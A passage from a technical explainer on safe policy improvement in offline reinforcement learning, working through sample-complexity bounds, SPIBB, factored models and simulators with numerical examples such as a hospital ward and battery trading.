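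| States | Cost of covering all pairs | Cost of many next states | Visits per pair for a bound below 2 | Visits per pair for a bound of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7.6 | 17.3 | 13 | about 5,000 |
| 100 | 9.0 | 69.3 | 40 | about 15,700 |
| 1,000 | 11.3 | 693 | 353 | about 141,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 18.2 | 693,147 | about 347,000 | about 139 million |

The row for 25 states, which describes the grid of Laroche and colleagues, shows why the largest error bound in their experiments was always 2. A single move with fewer than 13 visits is enough to push the maximum that high.

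These figures are slightly too low, because the proof treats each count as fixed in advance. In real records the count depends on what happened. For example, a patient adds another morning to the data only if they stay in the ward. A standard fix is to require the bound to hold for every count up to the size of the dataset, $T$, which adds $\ln T$ to the logarithm. With a million recorded moves in the grid, a bound of 0.1 would then require about 7,700 visits instead of 5,000.

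An error bound of 0.1 does not yet guarantee much about the return, because errors accumulate over many steps. Laroche and colleagues combine the count formula with Theorem 8 to find how many visits a guarantee about the return would take. For every state and action, the data must satisfy

$$N(x,a)\ \ge\ \frac{8V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{2|X||A|\,2^{|X|}}{\delta},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest size that a return can have. (The extra 2 in the logarithm is there because they estimate the rewards as well.) If every pair meets this condition, the best policy in the estimated model is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most $\zeta$ worse than the best policy in reality, and so at most $\zeta$ worse than the baseline.

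In the grid, $\gamma$ is 0.95 and no return is larger than 1. A slack of 0.1 is generous, since the baseline scores 0.4 and the best policy only 0.6. With that slack, the condition requires every estimated distribution to be within 0.0025 of the true one, which takes about 8.2 million visits per pair. The grid has 100 pairs, so the data would have to contain at least 820 million moves, even if they were spread evenly. Data from a baseline are never spread evenly. If the baseline makes some move only 1% of the time in a certain square, it has to pass through that square about 820 million times to collect enough visits to that pair.

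Some of the visits are needed only because we don't know where an action can lead. A move in the grid goes in the requested direction with probability 0.75, in the opposite direction with probability 0.05 and to each side with probability 0.1, so it has at most four outcomes. Someone who knew which four could replace $2^{25}$ with $2^4$ and would need about 2,100 visits instead of 5,000 for a bound of 0.1. Factored models, which divide a state into parts that change separately, also rely on this kind of knowledge.

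### What a screen image needs

If the state is instead an image of 84 by 84 pixels, each with one of 256 grey levels, there are $256^{7056}$ possible states, or about $10^{16{,}993}$. For the bound to fall below 2, the data would have to contain each action in each state about $10^{16{,}992}$ times.

That calculation includes every possible pattern of pixels, and nearly all of them are noise that no camera or game would produce. A fairer count for an old video game might be the number of states the machine's memory can hold. An Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of memory, which gives about $10^{308}$ states. The requirement is still impossible to meet with this smaller number.

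The main difficulty is that images almost never repeat exactly. A little sensor noise, a different shadow or a new digit in the score makes a new state. The action taken in that state has a count of 1, and every other action has a count of 0. At $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives 2.4 for a count of 1, even with a single state-action pair and no factor of $2^{|X|}$. This is above the maximum possible error of 2, so every error bound is 2.

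Assumption 1 still holds here, because it is trivially true when every bound is 2, even for an empty dataset. A robust method can run with these bounds, and the policy it returns is still safe.

But the robust regret method cannot improve on the baseline in a state where it has no information, unless an action's known immediate reward is high enough to outweigh anything that could follow. A bound of 2 on the drastic treatment leaves the ward's policy unchanged, as the bound of 1.2 did, because the treatment could be better or worse than the standard one. If every bound is 2 and no action has such a high reward, the method returns the baseline.

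### Three meanings of counting over the full state space

The common objection that these methods have to "count over the full state space" can refer to storing the counts, collecting enough data or computing the policy, which are very different problems.

Storing the counts is easy because a program only needs an entry for each state-action pair that occurs in the data. A million recorded transitions fill at most a million entries, however many images are possible.

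Computing the policy is harder. Laroche and colleagues use policy iteration, which calculates the value of the current policy in every state, chooses a better action wherever it can, and repeats this until nothing changes. With billions of states, this takes too long. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Castellini and others that uses Monte Carlo tree search instead. This search simulates possible futures from the present state only, so it doesn't have to visit every state.

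For images, the main obstacle is collecting enough data at every state-action pair. This is a statistical requirement that more memory or a better search cannot remove. Tree search still samples simulated futures from the estimated transition probabilities, even when an estimate rests on a single record.

### How much of the cost is unavoidable

A better inequality would slightly reduce the number of visits needed. In *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (2018), Mardia, Jiao and colleagues improve on a standard bound for every sample size and every number of outcomes, with the largest gains when there are many outcomes. They use the result to tighten limits on the L1 error.

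No inequality can remove the linear term from an L1 bound, though, because the error itself is that large. Suppose an action leads to 1,000 next states with equal probability, and the data contain the action 500 times. At least 500 of the next states never occur in the data, so the observed frequencies give them a probability of 0, although their true combined probability is at least one half. On average, 606 states are missing, and the L1 distance between the observed and true distributions is about 1.2. Weissman's inequality gives a bound of 1.67 for this action at $\delta=0.05$, which is not very far above the real error.

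Replacing the observed frequencies with a better estimate also helps little. Han, Jiao and Weissman (2015), in *Minimax Estimation of Discrete Distributions Under ℓ1 Loss*, consider distributions whose entropy (a measure of how unpredictable the outcome is) is at most $H$. As the number of samples $n$ grows, the worst-case expected error of the observed frequencies behaves like $2H/\ln n$, and the best possible estimator halves this to $H/\ln n$. Halving the error again requires squaring the number of samples, for example from 1,000 to a million.

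However, a guarantee about the return does not need the whole L1 distance to be small. The L1 distance came into Lemma 11 only as a limit on how far a transition error can change the expected value of the next state. Suppose we limit that change directly, for one value function $v$ chosen in advance, with values between $-V_{\max}$ and $V_{\max}$. Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over the pairs then give

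$$\Big|\sum_{x'}\big(P^*(x'\mid x,a)-\hat P(x'\mid x,a)\big)v(x')\Big|\ \le\ V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N(x,a)}\ln\frac{2|X||A|}{\delta}}.$$

This is the earlier bound times $V_{\max}$, with $2^{|X|}$ replaced by 2, which removes the term linear in $|X|$. With a million states, an error of at most $0.1\,V_{\max}$ takes about 3,800 visits per pair instead of 139 million. Fewer visits are enough because errors in the estimated probabilities of different next states mostly cancel when the values are averaged. If 500 of the 1,000 next states in the example are worth 1 and the others 0, the estimated average value is typically wrong by about 0.02, although the L1 distance is 1.2.

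But the inequality only holds for a value function that does not depend on the data, so it does not cover the value function of a policy optimised on the data. If the next states that occurred in the 500 records are worth 1 and all others are worth 0, the estimated value of the action is 1, while its true value is about 0.39, and the errors in the transition probabilities do not cancel. Optimisation tends to produce value functions of this kind, because the policy can learn to act well only in states that the data contain.

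One could require the inequality to hold for the value functions of all deterministic policies at once. There are $|A|^{|X|}$ such policies, so the logarithm grows by $|X|\ln|A|$, which is again linear in the number of states. For the grid this adds 34.7, twice the 17.3 we were trying to avoid. Another option is to split the records, choosing the policy with one part and checking it with the other. The policy's true value function is then independent of the records used for the check, but each step has less data.

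A third approach uses the value function $v^*$ of the best policy in the true environment. This function is unknown, but it does not depend on the records, so the inequality applies to it. If the expected value of $v^*$ is accurate to within $\epsilon$ at every pair, a short proof shows that the best policy in the estimated model loses at most $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ compared with the optimum. This avoids the linear term but adds another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. With the same slack of 0.1 and $\gamma=0.95$, the grid needs about 960 million visits per pair instead of 8.2 million, but an environment with a million states needs only 2.2 billion instead of 222 billion.

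So a guarantee about the return can avoid the linear term, even though the L1 bounds in Assumption 1 cannot. This makes no practical difference for images. With one fixed value function, an informative bound would take about 20,000 visits per pair instead of $10^{16{,}992}$, but a pair whose state never repeats has at most one visit.

### Replacing each action with yes-or-no questions

Wienhöft and colleagues remove the linear term another way, using what they call a two-successor transformation. It replaces an action that has many possible outcomes with a series of steps that each have two.

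In the ward, the standard treatment can lead to three states. The transformation splits this transition into two steps with two outcomes each. The first step determines whether the patient goes home and, if not, the second determines whether the patient stays in the ward. Of the 198 patients in the records, 80 went home. Of the remaining 118, 98 stayed and 20 died. The estimated probability of staying is therefore $\frac{118}{198}\times\frac{98}{118}=\frac{98}{198}$, as before. An action with $k$ possible next states becomes a chain of $k-1$ two-outcome steps, with $k-2$ auxiliary states between them. The auxiliary states offer no choice of action, give no reward and cause no discounting, so every policy has the same return in the transformed process as in the original one. The same is true of the estimated models.

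Each question has only two answers, so $2^2$ replaces $2^{|X|}$ in the count formula. There are more states to cover, up to $|X|^2|A|$ of them, but the number of states outside the exponent only enters through its logarithm. The required count becomes

$$N=\frac{32V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{8|X|^2|A|^2}{\delta}.$$

The factor is 32 instead of 8 because Wienhöft and colleagues derive the result for SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), an algorithm that copies the baseline at state-action pairs with few visits. The standard SPIBB formula has the same factor, but its logarithm is $\ln(2|X||A|2^{|X|}/\delta)$. The transformation appears only in the proof and leaves the algorithm unchanged, so nobody has to carry it out.

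Wienhöft and colleagues compare the formulas for four actions, a maximum return of 1, $\gamma=0.95$, $\delta=0.1$ and a slack of 0.1. These values give the following numbers of visits per pair.

| States | Standard SPIBB formula | Two-successor formula |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 31.9 million | 17.4 million |
| 100 | 100 million | 20.9 million |
| 250 | 234 million | 23.3 million |

By their formulas, the reduction is a factor of about 5 at 100 states and reaches 10 at 250, though they describe it as a factor of 10 at around 100 states. The standard formula is better when there are very few states. With four actions, the new one is better from seven states upwards.

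Wienhöft and colleagues also give a tighter version. When there are only two outcomes, one can calculate the posterior distribution of the unknown probability directly. If every probability was equally likely beforehand, this is a beta distribution, and its quantiles give a shorter interval than Weissman's inequality. Even with this version, they say, a process with 100 states would need more than 10 million visits per pair, which they call infeasible in practice.

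For their experiments they therefore picked a small threshold by hand, as users of SPIBB normally do. They calculated the slack that the standard formula gives for that threshold, and then the lower thresholds that give the same slack under the new formulas. They ran SPIBB 1,000 times with each threshold. In the 25-state grid, the lowest one began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data. Two other test problems, with 25 and 376 states, showed a similar pattern. This is good evidence that the standard threshold is more cautious than necessary. It is weaker evidence about the guarantee, because none of these thresholds is close to the millions of visits that a slack of 0.1 requires.

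The transformation does not reduce the L1 distance. For the action with 1,000 equally likely next states, only about 50 of the 500 records reach the question about the 900th state, too few to estimate the probability of each answer well. The theorem limits the loss in return, which can be small even when many individual probabilities are wrong.

For the 84 by 84 image, with four actions and $\delta=0.05$, the two-successor formula requires about 100 billion visits to each state-action pair. This is far fewer than the standard formula requires, but no dataset contains the same image 100 billion times.

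### When one image is not a whole state

So far we have treated a single image as a state. A state must contain everything that affects what happens next, and one image often does not. For example, one frame of a video game may show where a ball is but not which way it is moving. The experiments in *Deep SPI* therefore use four consecutive frames as the state. If each frame is 84 by 84 pixels, the number of possible states rises to about $10^{67{,}970}$.

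Leaving relevant information out of the state causes a problem that more visits cannot solve. Suppose that, among recorded frames that look alike, the ball is moving left in half and right in the other half. What happens next depends on how the game got there, and therefore on the policy that was playing. The counts approach an average that is right for the old policy but may be wrong for a new one, because there is no single distribution $P^*(\cdot\mid x,a)$ that holds for both. Murray and colleagues raised this kind of objection to the septic shock study.

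Simão, Suilen and Jansen (2023), in *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers*, study this situation. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, the decision maker sees an observation but not the true state. The full history of observations and actions can always serve as a state, but there are infinitely many histories and a long one never repeats. Simão and colleagues therefore assume that a limited memory is enough, meaning that every long history has the same consequences as some history of at most $k$ observations. A state then consists of the present observation and the content of the memory, and visits are counted for each such pair.

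A longer memory means more states to count. With $|Z|$ possible observations, a memory of $k$ of them alone has $(|Z|+1)^k$ possible contents. But a history grows by only one observation at a time, so each action has at most $|Z|$ possible outcomes. Simão and colleagues can therefore use $2^{|Z|}$ in the count formula, where applying it directly would give 2 to the power of the number of histories. This greatly reduces the number of visits needed when there are few possible observations, such as the walls a robot can sense around it. If the observation is an image, $|Z|$ is still $10^{16{,}993}$.

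The experiments test the method on three small problems, with 500 datasets of each size. In one problem, a voicemail system must decide whether to save or delete a message. It can ask the user, but it loses 1 point each time and the answer is unreliable. A correct decision earns 5 points, wrongly saving a message loses 10 and wrongly deleting one loses 20. The assumption about memory is false here because no fixed number of past answers contains all the relevant information.

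When the system remembered only the latest observation, SPIBB could return policies clearly worse than the baseline, even after Simão and colleagues raised the threshold from 5 visits to 50. With plenty of data, SPIBB settled on a deterministic policy with a lower return than the partly random baseline, because it had removed randomness that can make up for some missing memory. When the system remembered one more observation, SPIBB reliably improved on the baseline. In a maze where a memory of two observations is nearly sufficient, SPIBB was reliable with a threshold of only 5, apart from a drop in the worst 1% of runs.

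### The objection in Deep SPI

*Deep SPI* argues in Appendix D that the classical methods are unsuited to complex environments. Some parts of the argument are stronger than others.

They say the classical results cover only finite sets of states and actions, and so do not apply to continuous ones, such as the position and speed of a helicopter. This is true of the count formula, because it contains the number of states, $|X|$, which is infinite in a continuous space. Exact positions also never recur there.

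The paper gives visual inputs and the memory of a video game as examples of finite spaces with very many states. The error bounds must be small and hold for all state-action pairs, and the paper considers it "simply unlikely" that the data contain all the pairs. Strictly, the bounds can always hold, since 2 is always a valid bound. But the missing data rule out a useful bound, and therefore any improvement in the states concerned.

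SPIBB doesn't need data at every state-action pair, because it changes the policy only where there are enough visits. The authors accept this but call the required number of visits "gigantic". They describe it as linear in the size of the state-action space and exponential in the size of the encoding of $\gamma$ and the desired error $\zeta$. For $\zeta$, exponential growth in the number of digits is only quadratic growth in $1/\zeta$. Reducing $\zeta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 adds one digit and multiplies the count by 100.

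The claim that the required visits grow linearly with the number of states is true of the standard formula, though they grow only logarithmically with the number of actions. The claim isn't true of the best formula, because Wienhöft and colleagues reduced the growth with states to a logarithm in 2023. The appendix lists their paper among the standard methods without mentioning this. The conclusion still holds, because 100 states already require tens of millions of visits per state-action pair, which is infeasible.

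The last part of the objection is that the classical methods do not learn a representation, meaning a description of the state in which similar situations are close together. This part comes closest to explaining why counting fails for images. A table of counts treats two screens that differ in one pixel as unrelated states, so a million visits to one add nothing to the count of the other, even if every action has the same effect in both.

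## What a simulator supplies: the battery-trading example

A simulator is a program that returns a next state for any state and action, so it can produce more visits when the records contain too few. Whether these visits improve the error bound depends on which of the field's three meanings of "simulator" applies.

Petrik and colleagues use "simulator" for a model learned from records. Engineers also write simulators by hand from known physics. For example, a program can calculate how full a battery will be after an hour of charging without any records of that battery. In theoretical work, a simulator usually means access to the true dynamics. *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, a University of Washington lecture by Jamieson, gives the standard definition, in which the learner may name any state and action at any time and receives an independent draw from the true next-state distribution.

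| Kind of simulator | What it supplies | What the error bound must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from records | The estimate $\hat P$ | Luck in the records |
| Built by hand | An estimate that needs few or no records | Mistakes and omissions in the program |
| Exact sampling access | As many visits to each pair as the user can afford | Luck in the draws |

### Trading energy with a battery

The energy experiment in the 2016 paper combines a hand-built model with a learned one. A trader owns a battery and tries to buy energy when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. The underlying model comes from Petrik and Wu, in *Optimal Threshold Control for Energy Arbitrage with Degradable Battery Storage*. At each step the trader sees the charge $z$, the remaining capacity $s$ and the price level $\theta$, and chooses an amount $a$ to buy (or to sell, if $a$ is negative). Then

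$$z_{t+1}=z_t+a_t,\qquad s_{t+1}=s_t-d(z_t,a_t),\qquad \theta_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid\theta_t).$$

The function $d$ gives the capacity lost to wear. The reward is the money from the trade minus the cost of that wear. Only the price is random, and its next value depends on neither the battery nor the trade.

Petrik and colleagues divide the charge, the price and the trade into 10 levels each, which makes 1,000 state-action pairs, leaving capacity aside. Without any knowledge of batteries, one would have to estimate a next-state distribution for every pair. With 100 states, 10 actions and $\delta=0.05$, the count formula requires about 15,800 visits per pair for an error bound of 0.1, or 15.8 million in total. Someone who trusts the battery equations has to estimate only 10 distributions, one for each price level. Each needs about 2,450 observations, or 24,500 in total. The equations determine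 the next charge and capacity, so an error of 0.1 in the price distribution is also an error of 0.1 in the distribution over complete next states.

The hand-built part also helps with coverage. The price moves in the same way whatever the trader does, so a price record made under one policy is just as useful for evaluating another. Even prices from before the trader bought the battery could be used.

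Price data are still limited. Petrik and Wu based their price model on New England data from 2001 to 2013, when prices ranged from $24 to $312 per megawatt-hour. Thirteen years contain fewer than 4,750 day-to-day changes. If these were spread evenly over 10 price levels, each level would have about 475 observations and an error bound of 0.23. The 2016 experiment had many more samples of low prices than of high ones. By the same formula, a level with 2,000 observations has a bound of 0.11, and a level with 10 observations has a bound of 1.56.

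To get a realistic baseline, Petrik and colleagues merged the 10 price levels into three and solved that simpler problem precisely. They then compared the approximate regret algorithm with the reward-adjusted method, the robust method and plain optimisation of the estimated model. Averaged over 5 runs, the approximate algorithm gave the largest improvement for most sample sizes. They attribute this to its ability to keep the baseline policy at some prices and change it at others.

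Five runs are even weaker evidence of safety than the 40 runs of the customer grid. The algorithm's unproved shortcut is also hard to justify here because it treats the price forecast as exact when the trader follows the baseline and as uncertain otherwise, even though the trader's choice does not affect the price.

The model and the environment used the same battery equations, so the experiment does not test those either. Petrik and Wu show how much one omission can matter by simulating five years of trading with two policies, one optimised with battery wear in the model and one without it. The policy optimised without wear used up more than twice as much capacity as the other, and the lost capacity cost more than the trades earned. Their wear model leaves out temperature and current, which they consider controllable in an electricity grid, and they note that actual wear depends on the particular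 battery. They also assume the trades are too small to affect the market. For a large trader, the next price would depend on the action, so 10 distributions would no longer be enough.

Even 10 distributions can be too many for a formal guarantee over a long horizon. The experiment uses a discount factor of 0.9999. At that value, Theorem 8, on optimising the estimated model, is informative only if every error bound is below about 0.0001, which would take 2.4 billion observations of each price level.

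### Querying a learned simulator

A learned simulator can produce a million transitions in seconds. To see what they are worth, let $P_{\text{sim}}$ be the simulator's own next-state distribution for some state and action, and let $\tilde P$ be the frequencies that a user observes by querying it. Then

$$\|P^*-\tilde P\|_1\ \le\ \|P^*-P_{\text{sim}}\|_1+\|P_{\text{sim}}-\tilde P\|_1.$$

More queries shrink the last term, which is the sampling error. They leave the distance between the simulator and reality unchanged.

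In the ward example, both patients recorded as receiving the drastic treatment went home, so a simulator built from those records sends every patient home after that treatment. After a million queries, the count formula gives an error bound of 0.0037, which is valid for the distance between the observed frequencies and the simulator's probabilities. But the distance between those frequencies and the real ward's probabilities is 1, as it was with two records. Anyone who used the number of simulated visits as $N(x,a)$ would break Assumption 1 and recommend the drastic treatment for everybody.

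Chow and colleagues (2015) avoid this mistake. They use simulated data to find a policy, but they take the simulator's error as a separate input. Their bound on the gap between simulated and true returns depends on that error but not on the number of simulated transitions. The error has to come from real records or from knowledge of the system, such as the battery equations.

Jiang (2018), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning With an Imperfect Model*, proves that a simulator that is wrong at only one state-action pair can be useless in the worst case if nobody knows which pair it is. The number of real trajectories needed then still grows with the number of states.

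Suppose there are 1,000 rooms, each with a lever that pays out half the time in the simulator. In reality, one lever always pays. The simulator treats all the rooms alike, so the only way to find the good lever is to try real ones. For safe policy improvement, the danger is a lever that never pays. Assumption 1 bounds the error for each state-action pair separately, so it cannot express that only one pair is wrong. Since any lever could be the bad one, every lever needs an error bound large enough to allow for never paying.

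Jiang also identifies conditions that rule out such cases, and gives two algorithms whose need for real data does not grow with the number of states or actions. But these algorithms learn by trying policies in the real environment, which a hospital with only old records wants to avoid.

### Sampling the true dynamics at will

Exact sampling access removes the difference between simulator and reality and also solves the coverage problem. The ward's doctors have two records of the drastic treatment because they seldom use it. With sampling access, they could sample as many outcomes of it as of the standard treatment. No hospital can do this, but some environments are programs that allow it. For example, a user can restart a video game in an emulator from a saved state as often as they like.

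Conservative policy iteration, which Sham Kakade and John Langford introduced in 2002, assumes weaker access. The learner can restart the process from a state drawn from a fixed distribution, but cannot choose the state. If the distribution is broad, the restarts yield data on states that the current policy rarely reaches. Historical records allow no restarts, because nobody can return a patient to an earlier condition and try another drug.

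How many samples does full access require? Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, analyse a method that samples every state-action pair equally often, builds the estimated model and calculates the value of each action in it. For $N$ pairs and rewards between 0 and 1, all these values are within $\varepsilon$ of the true optimal ones, with probability at least $1-\delta$, after a total of

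$$T=\frac{68\,N}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{12N}{\delta}$$

samples. For $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 3.4 million samples per pair with 1,000 pairs and 5.2 million with a million pairs. The cost per pair hardly changes, but the total rises from 3.4 billion to 5.2 trillion.

Bounding the error at every step by the range of possible returns would give an exponent of 4. Azar and colleagues get an exponent of 3 by using the variance instead. The variance of a return is the discounted sum of the variances that the individual steps contribute, and it cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. The outcome therefore cannot be very uncertain at every step, so the errors add up more slowly.

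They also prove a matching lower bound, which shows that, up to constants, no algorithm can estimate the optimal action values in every problem with fewer samples. So even with a simulator, the number of samples needed grows with the number of state-action pairs. When the state is a screen image, there are too many pairs to sample each one even once.

Later work reduced the amount of data at which such guarantees begin to apply. According to *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2020), a 2013 version of the analysis by Azar and colleagues guaranteed a near-optimal policy only when the total number of samples exceeded about $|X|^2|A|/(1-\gamma)^2$, so the number needed per state-action pair again grew with the number of states. By 2020 this threshold had fallen to $|X||A|/(1-\gamma)^2$. The paper lowers it to $|X||A|/(1-\gamma)$,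 ignoring logarithms, and below that no method is guaranteed to beat a random guess. With $\gamma=0.99$, this last step reduces the minimum from the order of 10,000 samples per pair to the order of 100.

These totals can be far smaller than $|X|^2|A|$, the number of transition probabilities in the model. A good policy thus needs less data than an accurate model. To prove this, Li and colleagues have to handle the fact that the best policy depends on the data. For each pair, they build an altered model that omits that pair's samples. They also add a tiny random amount to every reward, which breaks near-ties between policies so that the altered and estimated models have the same best policy. That policy is then independent of the omitted samples, so the inequality for a fixed value function applies to them.

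All these results concern finding a nearly optimal policy. Checking one candidate against the baseline is much easier with exact sampling access, because the user can run both policies and compare their returns. In the 25-state grid, returns lie between −1 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 2,400 runs of each policy are enough for the average gain to overstate the true gain by no more than 0.1, with probability 95%. This calculation does not depend on the number of states, so the check would work equally well with screen images. However, the candidate must be chosen before the runs, and the simulator must be exact. With a learned simulator, the same 2,400 runs would only show which policy is better in the simulator.

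### Counting parts of a state

The battery problem needs little data partly because its state consists of separate parts, and the next price depends only on the current price. Factored models extend this idea to problems where no transition probabilities are known in advance. Simão and Spaan (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping in Factored Environments*, give the example of heating three rooms. The first room shares a wall only with the second, so its next temperature depends on the current temperatures of those two rooms but not the third's.

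Suppose each of three rooms has 10 possible temperatures, which makes 1,000 states, and the data contain a certain heater setting 5 times in each state. An ordinary table has 5 records per state for predicting the first room's next temperature. A factored model has 50, because it combines the records from all 10 temperatures of the third room. It also estimates a distribution over only 10 outcomes instead of 1,000.

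In general, a factored model writes the probability of the next state as a product with one factor for each variable. This requires that each variable depend on few others and that, given the present state and the action, the next values be independent of one another. The errors of the factors can add up. With $k$ variables, each factor must therefore be accurate to within $\epsilon/k$ for the whole distribution to be accurate to within $\epsilon$. The required number of observations for variable $i$ is

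$$m_i=\frac{2k^2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{|Q|\,2^{D_i}}{\delta},$$

where $D_i$ is the number of values the variable can take and $|Q|$ is the number of separate distributions to estimate.

The savings are largest when there are many variables. Ten rooms in a row have 10 billion states. With four heater settings, $\delta=0.05$ and an error bound of 0.1, the ordinary count formula requires 1.4 trillion visits to each of 40 billion state-action pairs. In the factored model, each room depends on at most three temperatures, and each combination of these temperatures and a heater setting needs about 406,000 observations. Each recorded step provides an observation for every room, so 1.6 billion steps could be enough if they covered the combinations evenly, though that is still a lot of data for a heating system.

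Simão and Spaan combine factored models with SPIBB. Their algorithm changes the policy at a state-action pair only if every relevant factor has enough observations. It requires the list of dependencies as input. The algorithm reduces the data needed but not the computation, because it still goes through all the states to compute a policy.

The test used Taxi, a standard problem with 500 states and four variables in which a taxi must pick up and deliver a passenger. The factored version of SPIBB began to improve on the baseline with 20 recorded trajectories, whereas ordinary SPIBB needed 50. The returns with 50 trajectories, over 1,000 repetitions, were as follows.

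| Method | Mean return | Return exceeded in 99% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −25.9 | −27.1 |
| Optimising the ordinary estimated model | −16.4 | −27.2 |
| Optimising the factored estimated model | 5.6 | −4.7 |
| SPIBB | −24.4 | −26.5 |
| Factored SPIBB | −5.9 | −9.7 |

With this much data, the factored model did well even without SPIBB's protection. The protection mattered when there were only a few trajectories, since optimising either estimated model could then produce policies worse than the baseline.

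Another experiment used SysAdmin, a network of eight machines, with a baseline that always took the second-best action. The data contained only one action for each state, so ordinary SPIBB could not change the policy. The factored version could, because the data included the other actions in different states that matched on the relevant variables. No other kind of method improved on this baseline.

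These experiments are good evidence that pooling saves data but weaker evidence that the algorithms are safe. Simão and Spaan searched for the lowest thresholds that kept each algorithm safe on each problem, so the safe results are partly due to how the thresholds were chosen. For SysAdmin they settled on 10 observations per factor, while their formula requires more than 100,000 for an error bound of 0.1.

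### Learning the dependencies

In many applications, no expert can list the dependencies between variables. Simão and Spaan's *Structure Learning for Safe Policy Improvement* estimates them from the same records, given a limit on how many variables can influence any one variable. One of its two methods uses the fact that once a prediction includes the right variables, adding others does not change it. The other, called k-meteorologists, compares the prediction errors of different sets of variables and discards the sets that do worse. If the remaining sets disagree or have too few observations, the algorithm keeps the baseline. The safety proof still holds as long as the learning method, with high probability, either predicts accurately or reports that it cannot.

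In a simulated stock-trading problem, the algorithm found the optimal policy with about 50 trajectories when it knew the dependencies, and with about 200 when it learned them with k-meteorologists. Ordinary SPIBB needed 10,000. In Taxi, where the dependencies fit this kind of model less well, both learning methods were slightly more cautious than ordinary SPIBB. The authors again tuned the thresholds for safe behaviour, and they ran only 50 repetitions, too few to measure the worst 1% of runs.

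### Why pixels are the wrong parts

An image already consists of parts, so one could treat each pixel as a variable, which gives 7,056 variables for an 84 by 84 image. Even if each pixel depended only on the 3 by 3 patch around it in the previous frame, a patch with 256 grey levels has about $5\times10^{21}$ possible contents. Learning which pixels each one depends on would be no easier, because there are about $10^{29}$ ways to choose 9 pixels out of 7,056. The dependencies are also not always local. In many games, an event on one side of the screen changes a digit of the score on the other.

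Pixels also violate the requirement that the next values be independent of one another. Suppose a ball of 2 by 2 pixels jumps left or right with equal probability. Each of the four pixels on the left is then lit half the time, and so is each of the four on the right. A factored model with exactly the right probability for every pixel treats all eight as independent, so it gives each of the two real outcomes a probability of 1 in 256. The remaining probability goes to images with broken balls, two balls or no ball. The model's L1 error is 1.98, almost the maximum of 2, and more data would not reduce it.

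The problem disappears if the ball's position is a single variable. The structure-learning methods can find which variables influence the ball, but someone has to supply the position first, and a camera or game screen supplies only pixels. A learned world model may be able to extract such variables from images, but counting how often their values occur would not measure the errors the network makes in extracting them.

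## Keeping the baseline where visits are few: SPIBB

Pooling records from similar states requires knowing, or being able to learn, how a state divides into parts. SPIBB, the 2019 method of Laroche and colleagues, does not need this knowledge. Many state-action pairs will never have enough visits, so SPIBB keeps the baseline policy at those pairs and improves the policy at the others.

### Which probabilities may change

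The user supplies the data, the baseline policy and a threshold $N_\wedge$. The algorithm then works as follows.

1. Count the visits to each state-action pair, and mark every pair with fewer than $N_\wedge$ visits as rare.
2. Build the estimated model from the observed frequencies.
3. Starting with the baseline, calculate what each action is worth in the estimated model under the current policy.
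4. In each state, give every rare action exactly its baseline probability. Give all the remaining probability to the well-visited action with the highest estimated value.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the policy stops changing.

Take one state with four actions and a threshold of 10.

| Action | Visits | Estimated value | Baseline | Plain optimisation | SPIBB | Relaxed SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
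| 1 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 25 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Plain optimisation puts all the probability on action 1, which has the highest estimated value after three visits. SPIBB keeps actions 1 and 4 at their baseline probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2. The remaining 0.7 goes to action 3 because it has a higher estimated value than action 2.

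The last column shows a relaxed variant in which the baseline probability of a rare action is only an upper limit. It assigns probability starting with the action that looks best. Action 1 gets its limit of 0.1, and action 3, which has no limit, gets the other 0.9, leaving nothing for action 4.

Laroche and colleagues give a safety proof for the first version but not for the relaxed one. The low estimated value of action 4 comes from two visits, which may have been unlucky. If the action is really worth 1.2 and the other estimates are correct, the baseline earns 0.74 in this state, SPIBB earns 0.82, and the relaxed version earns 0.72, which is less than the baseline.

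The ward's records contain two uses of the drastic treatment, both lucky, so a threshold of 10 classes it as rare. SPIBB keeps it at one morning in 100, and the standard treatment already has the other 99, so the policy doesn't change. If both patients had died, the relaxed version of SPIBB would have dropped the drastic treatment and gained 0.7, while the proven version would have kept it.

SPIBB can therefore only move probability between actions that the baseline already takes fairly often. If the baseline takes an action 1% of the time in a given state, it has to visit that state about 1,000 times to take the action 10 times.

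In return, SPIBB takes hardly longer than ordinary policy iteration, whereas the robust regret problem is NP-hard. Laroche and colleagues start from a related goal, maximising the return in the estimated model while losing at most $\zeta$ against the baseline under every model in the uncertainty set. SPIBB solves this problem only approximately, by searching a smaller set of policies that they can prove safe.

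### What Theorem 2 guarantees

Let $\pi$ be the policy that SPIBB returns and $\hat P$ the estimated model. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true return of $\pi$ is at most $\zeta$ below the baseline's, where

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2|X||A|\,2^{|X|}}{\delta}}\;-\;\big(\rho(\pi,\hat P)-\rho(\pi_b,\hat P)\big).$$

The paper's main text has the logarithm outside the square root. Its appendix has it under the root, as do Scholl et al. and Wienhöft et al. when they restate the theorem.

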